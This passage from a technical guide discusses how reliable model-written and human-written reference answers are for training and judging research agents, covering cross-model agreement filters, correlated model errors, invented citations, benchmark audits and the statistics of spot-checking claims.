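Jiang and colleagues tested their students on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Imitating 100,000 answers by GPT-4o mini lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score from 66.8 to 60.4, while training on 10,000 instructions with the keyword reward raised it slightly, to 67.9. The drop may have come from forgetting rather than from false claims in the answers, and imitating only 10,000 answers left the score almost unchanged, at 66.1. Still, imitating the 100,000 answers raised the student's average on the five open-ended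 benchmarks from 9.6 to 30.5, which shows that a student can lose knowledge while its answers become more appealing.

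## Agreement between models as a filter

Voting over several references limits how much one false claim can affect a judge's score, but it leaves the claim in the report. An agreement filter removes such claims before training. It relies on the idea that two models are unlikely to invent the same wrong date, so a date that both give is probably right. The filter works less well the more often models make the same mistakes.

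### How the filter works

1. A model splits the reference report into separate claims, such as "The law dates from 2023".
2. It turns each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "What year does the law date from?"
3. One or more other models answer the question without seeing the reference. If they saw it, they might simply follow it, as judges usually do.
4. A judge decides whether each answer matches the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
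5. The developer keeps the claims that match and drops or flags the rest.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a similar filter called Finch-Zk. Other models answer reworded versions of the original prompt, and a judge compares each sentence of the first answer with their answers. A match scores 0, a contradiction scores 1, and a comparison that shows neither scores 0.5. The filter flags sentences with a high average score.

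On a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had labeled the factual errors, Finch-Zk caught 53.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 45.8% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Deleting every flagged sentence would therefore have removed more true sentences than false ones. Using several models instead of one to supply the comparison answers raised the F1 score for sentences only from 48.5 to 49.2.

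### A worked illustration

All the inputs here are assumed. Two models each get 10% of claims wrong, and when both are wrong about a claim, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims. If the second model is wrong on half of the claims the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
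| Both models right | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Claims the filter accepts | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Accepted claims that are wrong | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| True claims in the reference that the filter drops | 10.0% | 5.6% |

The filter improves the reference whether the models' errors are independent or shared, since 10% of the claims were wrong before filtering. But a developer who assumed the errors were independent would expect about one in 136 accepted claims to be false, when with shared errors it would be about one in 29.

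The errors that survive the filter are also likely to do the most harm in training, because a wrong reference misleads an agent only if the agent sometimes makes the same mistake. The filter removes most mistakes that only the reference's author would make, but it leaves those that two models share, which the agent may well make too.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42.3% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33% and 12.7%. The 60% in the illustration is therefore realistic for questions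 with four options. The rate could be lower for free-text answers, which can be wrong in more ways.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. If one had written a reference and the other had checked it, nearly all the errors they both made would have passed the check.

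Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On four-option questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 81.3% of questions. In the illustration, the pair with shared errors agrees on 88%, for a similarity of 0.36, while the independent pair scores 0.01. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

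Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

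effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. The shared errors in the illustration correspond to a correlation of 0.44. If the correlation were 0.56 and the other assumptions stayed the same, 4.0% of accepted claims would be wrong.

Choosing a checker from another company helps less than a developer might hope. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured error correlations between models on exam and mathematics questions, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured them across 17 models answering questions about images.

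| Source | Same family or company | Different families or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear difference between model families when 15 small models estimated quantities. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so averaging their estimates would not have removed the error.

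Pairing a strong model with a much weaker one lowers the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. If the second model in the illustration had that error rate and correlation, the filter would drop a third of the reference's true claims. Of the claims it accepted, 4.2% would still be wrong, because the weaker model makes so many mistakes that some coincide with the reference's.

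The reliability of agreement depends more on the subject than on which companies' models are compared. Liu had four models from different developers solve problems independently. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the shared mistakes on GPQA came from a tendency common to all four, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Research reports are full of specialized facts, so the science and law results are probably a better guide than the math result.

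### Invented citations

Agreement between models is a much better test of whether a cited work exists than of whether its year is correct, because there are far more ways to invent a paper than to get a year wrong. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models from seven developers to list papers on topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. The models had no web search, and they did not include the largest leading models.

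A program looked up 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored each match from 0 to 100, weighting the title 60% and the authors and year 20% each, and classed anything below 80 as fabricated. By this rule, the fabrication rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Models that cited the title | Titles that matched a real paper |
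|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Naser also gives 95.6% for three or more models, which fits the table if each row covers an exact number of models. Asking one model the same question three times worked nearly as well as asking two models. Of the titles that appeared only once, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

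Fewer of the papers cited by only one model were invented than the low figure suggests. Of the citations classed as fabricated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. GPT-4.1 mini searched the web for 75 citations in that range and found that 71 were real. Counting them as real lowers the range of fabrication rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. When a model slightly garbles a real title, other models are unlikely to give the same wording. Part of the increase from 16.5% to 87.4% is therefore probably due to more accurate wording rather than to more of the papers being real.

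*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that models also rarely repeated published fabrications. The titles the models supplied had an average similarity of 0.34 to those fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even when models agree on a title, the rest of the citation may still be wrong, and the paper may not support the claim. In the same biomedical test, models listed the authors correctly for only 51.7% of the real papers they identified. A developer can also look up a title directly in the databases that Naser used, so agreement between models is most useful for works that no database covers.

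### True claims that only one model found

A filter that requires agreement also discards correct information. A developer usually picks the strongest available model to write the reference because it produces correct claims that other models miss, and those are the claims the other models are least able to confirm. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

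The loss would be severe if a developer compared whole reports instead of asking about each claim. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one commercial agent on the same prompt. It measures the overlap between two reports as the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was about 0.12 for named entities, such as organizations and people, and just over 0.01 for citations. If two reports had 100 citations each, an overlap of 0.01 would mean that they shared about two. The filter would discard the other 98 in each report, though most of them could be good sources.

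Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, offer some evidence that claims found by a single model are often true. Three models wrote encyclopedias from memory, each starting from the same topic and following the links it created. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three. Among claims that the available evidence could settle, accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points lower for subjects outside this shared core, but the evidence settled fewer of the claims about those subjects. In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's claims, the evidence supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% open, some of which may have been false.

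If the reference serves as an answer key, an agent that finds a rare fact gets no credit once the filter has deleted that fact, and may lose credit if the judge discourages additions. GRPO would then favor reports that stay with widely known facts. Developers can limit this by treating a missing answer differently from a contradiction. If another model gives a different year for the law, the claim needs checking. If the other model gives no year, that isn't evidence against the claim, and the developer can keep it when a cited page supports it.

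### When the models read the same web pages

Checking models can confirm rare facts more easily if they can search the web, but they may then agree because they read the same false page. In early 2024, researchers in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two preprints about it online. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all presenting it as real. An agreement filter using all three would have accepted the claim that the disease was real, even though one of the preprints stated that it was made up. The models may have picked up the claim from training data or from a search, but in either case it came from one team.

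Models that use the same search engine will often see the same pages. When Shao and colleagues sent identical queries to Google twice in quick succession, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results matched. Different models would word their queries differently, which should lower the overlap.

Correct pages can also mislead several models in the same way. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after February 16, 2026. In August, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, a job Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

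Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten saved search results for each question. For seven of nine kinds of failure, the odds of failing were 1.84 to 6.46 times as high on prompts that Luna had also failed using its own search. Search raised accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, but it left errors that several models shared. A filter based on agreement would count the models' agreement on those errors as confirmation.

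Requiring the checking models to open their sources should remove some of these errors. Answers based only on the short previews in search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. In a separate test of 50 sports claims, one model accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in its prompt.

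Reading the pages doesn't help if they all repeat one mistaken source. *GauntletScore* (2026), a system for checking claims against documents, counts evidence with a common origin only once. An agreement filter with this rule would count three models citing the same news article as one confirmation. It would also have to count separate articles as one source if they copied their date from the same press release, which a program can't detect by comparing web addresses.

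## Human checks of reference answers

If models all took a mistake from the same source, comparing their answers can't reveal it. A person who knows the subject may recognize the mistake or know of a better source. But experts are expensive, and they also make mistakes, both when writing answers and when checking them.

### An audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Leading models had to fail a question before it went on to two stages of expert review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

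In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Independent experts and FutureHouse's literature-search agent Crow compared the official answers with published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

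People wrote these answers and others reviewed them, so human authorship alone doesn't make a reference reliable. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

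Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the benchmark, had already offered the public rewards for reports of major errors a month after announcing it. After the audit, the benchmark's makers ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and Phan and colleagues put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. That is well below FutureHouse's figure, perhaps because the two teams treated doubtful cases differently.

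### How selecting hard questions collects wrong answers

Ríos traces the errors to the rule that leading models had to fail a question for it to be included. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question is included.

Suppose experts submit 100 questions to a benchmark that keeps only those the models fail, and 10 of the questions have wrong official answers. If the models fail 30% of the 90 sound questions, the benchmark keeps 27 of them. If it also keeps all 10 flawed questions, it has 37 questions and 27% of its official answers are wrong, up from 10% of the submissions.

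Developers can cause the same problem in training by keeping only the questions on which their agent earns low rewards. Some of these questions are hard, but on others the agent may be right and the reference wrong. Low-reward questions are therefore a good place to look for reference errors, but the error rate among them will be higher than in the whole set.

### No Free Labels: judges with good and bad references

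In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. They found that 15 of the answers were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that there was no triangle.

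Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references by hand. They also had finance experts write 160 new questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They had each of these answers verified at least twice. Six models then answered all 200 questions, and people marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models also served as judges, using prompts that described the reference as always correct.

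The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Task | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mark one answer | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mark one answer | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | Pick the correct answer of two | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
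| Qwen2.5 7B | Pick the correct answer of two | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

A better reference can make up for a weaker judge, but not on every task. Krumdick and colleagues highlight that, when marking single answers, the small Qwen model with human references did better than GPT-4o with its own references (0.63 to 0.52). When comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4o with its own references did better (0.64 to 0.56).

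GPT-4o's own references were least useful on questions it couldn't answer. When it chose between two answers to these questions, agreement was 0.28 without a reference, 0.14 with its own reference and 0.80 with one written by a human. The first two figures are too uncertain to show that its own references lowered agreement, but they clearly didn't raise it.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether references have to come from people. They took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and changed only the reference.

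| Reference | Agreement with the human marks |
|---|---|
| Written or corrected by people | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the top two rows was not statistically significant. A developer can therefore let a model write the reference answers and pay people only to verify them. A wrong reference answer was much worse than none, mainly because judges rejected correct answers that contradicted it.

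The design favors the human references in one respect. The human graders saw those references and were told to treat them as correct. A judge given the same reference would tend to agree with the graders even where the reference was wrong, though repeated verification should have made such cases rare.

Checking a reference answer takes less time than writing one. The dataset released with *No Free Labels* lists a time for each human judgment, without giving the unit. The median of the first 47 entries is 276, which would be under five minutes if the unit is seconds. But the people making these judgments had a verified answer in front of them, while someone checking a claim in a research report has to find the evidence first.

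### Designing a spot audit

Few developers could afford to have experts check every claim in a large set of reference reports. If 100 reports contain 100 factual claims each and a check takes 15 minutes, a full check takes 2,500 hours. Checking 120 claims takes 30 hours. A spot audit of that size could work as follows:

1. A program splits all the reports into claims and tests their links, so that experts don't spend time on dead pages.
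2. The developer draws 60 claims at random from the whole list.
3. The developer draws another 60 from the claims most likely to be wrong, such as those about recent events, those that give figures and those with a single source.
4. A model turns each claim into a question that doesn't reveal the answer. The checker finds sources and writes down an answer before seeing the reference.
5. The checker then reads the claim and its cited source, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled on the date the report describes.
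6. Another expert reviews every claim marked as contradicted.

The developer should decide beforehand how to count unsettled claims. In FutureHouse's audit, counting the 20% that depended on interpretation as errors would have raised the error rate from about 30% to about 50%.

Sampling claims from many reports gives more information than reading a few reports in full, because errors in the same report often share a cause, such as one bad source. The formula for the effective number of judges also applies to claims. If the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.1, 20 claims from one report give about as much information as 7 independent claims, and 60 claims from three reports, 20 from each, give about as much as 21.

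The claims to be checked should come from the files that the training program reads, because errors can enter after the experts have finished. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels. It labeled a clause compliant if a particular phrase was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. An agent then lost credit for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the system that automatically revised its prompt responded by deleting the correct tax rules. An audit of the reviewers' original comments would have found no error.

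### Why the checker should start with the sources

A checker who reads the reference first may look only for evidence that confirms it. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns against letting people approve a model's output without scrutiny when they prepare evaluation materials, and suggests that people do the first step themselves.

An experiment with a model judge supports the same conclusion. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge checked summaries of articles for unsupported statements. It wrongly flagged 31% of sound material when it had only the article and 70% when it also had a reference summary. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference, even with the article available. People may behave differently, but putting the sources first takes little extra effort.

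The developer can also measure how many errors the checker misses by adding claims known to be false. If the checker catches 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones. Planted errors should be as plausible as real ones, or the test will overstate how many errors the checker catches.

### What 60 correct claims show

If a share p of all claims is false, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly drawn claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% false and 60 claims drawn, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Finding no errors in 60 claims therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the error rate. The usual shortcut for this bound is to divide 3 by the number of claims drawn, which also gives 5%.

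The bound rises quickly once the checker finds errors.

| Errors in 60 claims | Error rate in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

These bounds assume that the checker catches every error. A checker who catches 80% of errors and finds none in 60 claims can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 6%.

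The bounds also apply only to the random sample. Suppose a fifth of all claims are risky, and the checker finds 6 errors in a sample of 60 risky claims and 1 error in a sample of 60 others. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 5.8%. Weighting each group by its share of all claims gives the correct estimate of about 3.3% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.7%).

An audit that finds no errors leaves the references unchanged. In the set of 10,000 claims, 9,880 remain unchecked, and if the error rate were just under the bound, more than 480 of those would be false. Lowering the bound to 1% requires checking about 300 claims and finding no errors, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

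The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all the reports. If every claim in one of the 100 reports were false, the overall error rate would be 1%, and a random sample of 60 claims would include none from that report 55% of the time. A random sample can miss errors that follow a pattern, such as outdated figures, in the same way. The extra sample of risky claims is meant to find them.

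### When to check everything

One error in a random sample of 60 claims is not enough reason for a full check, because 45% of such samples will contain at least one false claim even if only 1% of all claims are false. If the true rate were 5%, only about 3% of samples would contain seven or more errors. If a sample does contain that many, a developer who can accept a rate of at most 5% should check every claim or replace the references.

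For results in between, the developer can sample more claims. After one error in 60, another 33 correct claims bring the upper bound back to 5%. But the extra sampling makes the audit more lenient. A set with 5% errors would pass 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% if a single error meant failure. The developer should therefore set the rules before seeing any results.

The cause of an error can matter more than the number of errors, because correcting only the sampled claims would leave the same fault in others. If a false claim comes from an old web page, the developer should check every claim that cites the page. If two errors are outdated figures, the developer should check every figure that changes often, even if the rest of the sample is clean. Several errors in one report are a reason to check the whole report.

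A reference report used as an answer key needs a stricter limit on errors than one used for comparison, because the judge is instructed to trust the key. If a full check costs too much, the developer can remove the doubtful types of claim from the key and score them against retrieved sources instead.

### Disclosing model-written labels

Developers who can't have people check everything can at least state what people did check. Wahi does this for a benchmark that rates the quality of code in 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on a five-point scale. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges using a model as ground truth despite arguing against doing so, and explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

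The disclosure suggests a second explanation for a drop in the results. One judge prompt matched the labels exactly for 80% of a 15-directory subset but 51.9% of the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, since the prompt had been tuned on the subset. The subset is probably the 15 directories that the engineers scored. If so, the prompt matched only about 41% of the model's labels, and the drop could also come from the switch from the engineers' labels to the model's.

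Readers can easily miss a disclosure that appears in only one section. Wahi writes that the paper avoids calling the labels "expert human labels" because most of them aren't, but the paper's list of contributions uses that phrase. A reader who saw only the list would think that people had scored all 54 directories.

For reference reports, the disclosure could be a sentence beside the scores, such as "Gemini Deep Research wrote all 100 references in May 2026; experts checked 60 randomly chosen claims and found two errors." The developer should also report how many claims remained unsettled and whether it corrected only the two errors or looked for others like them.
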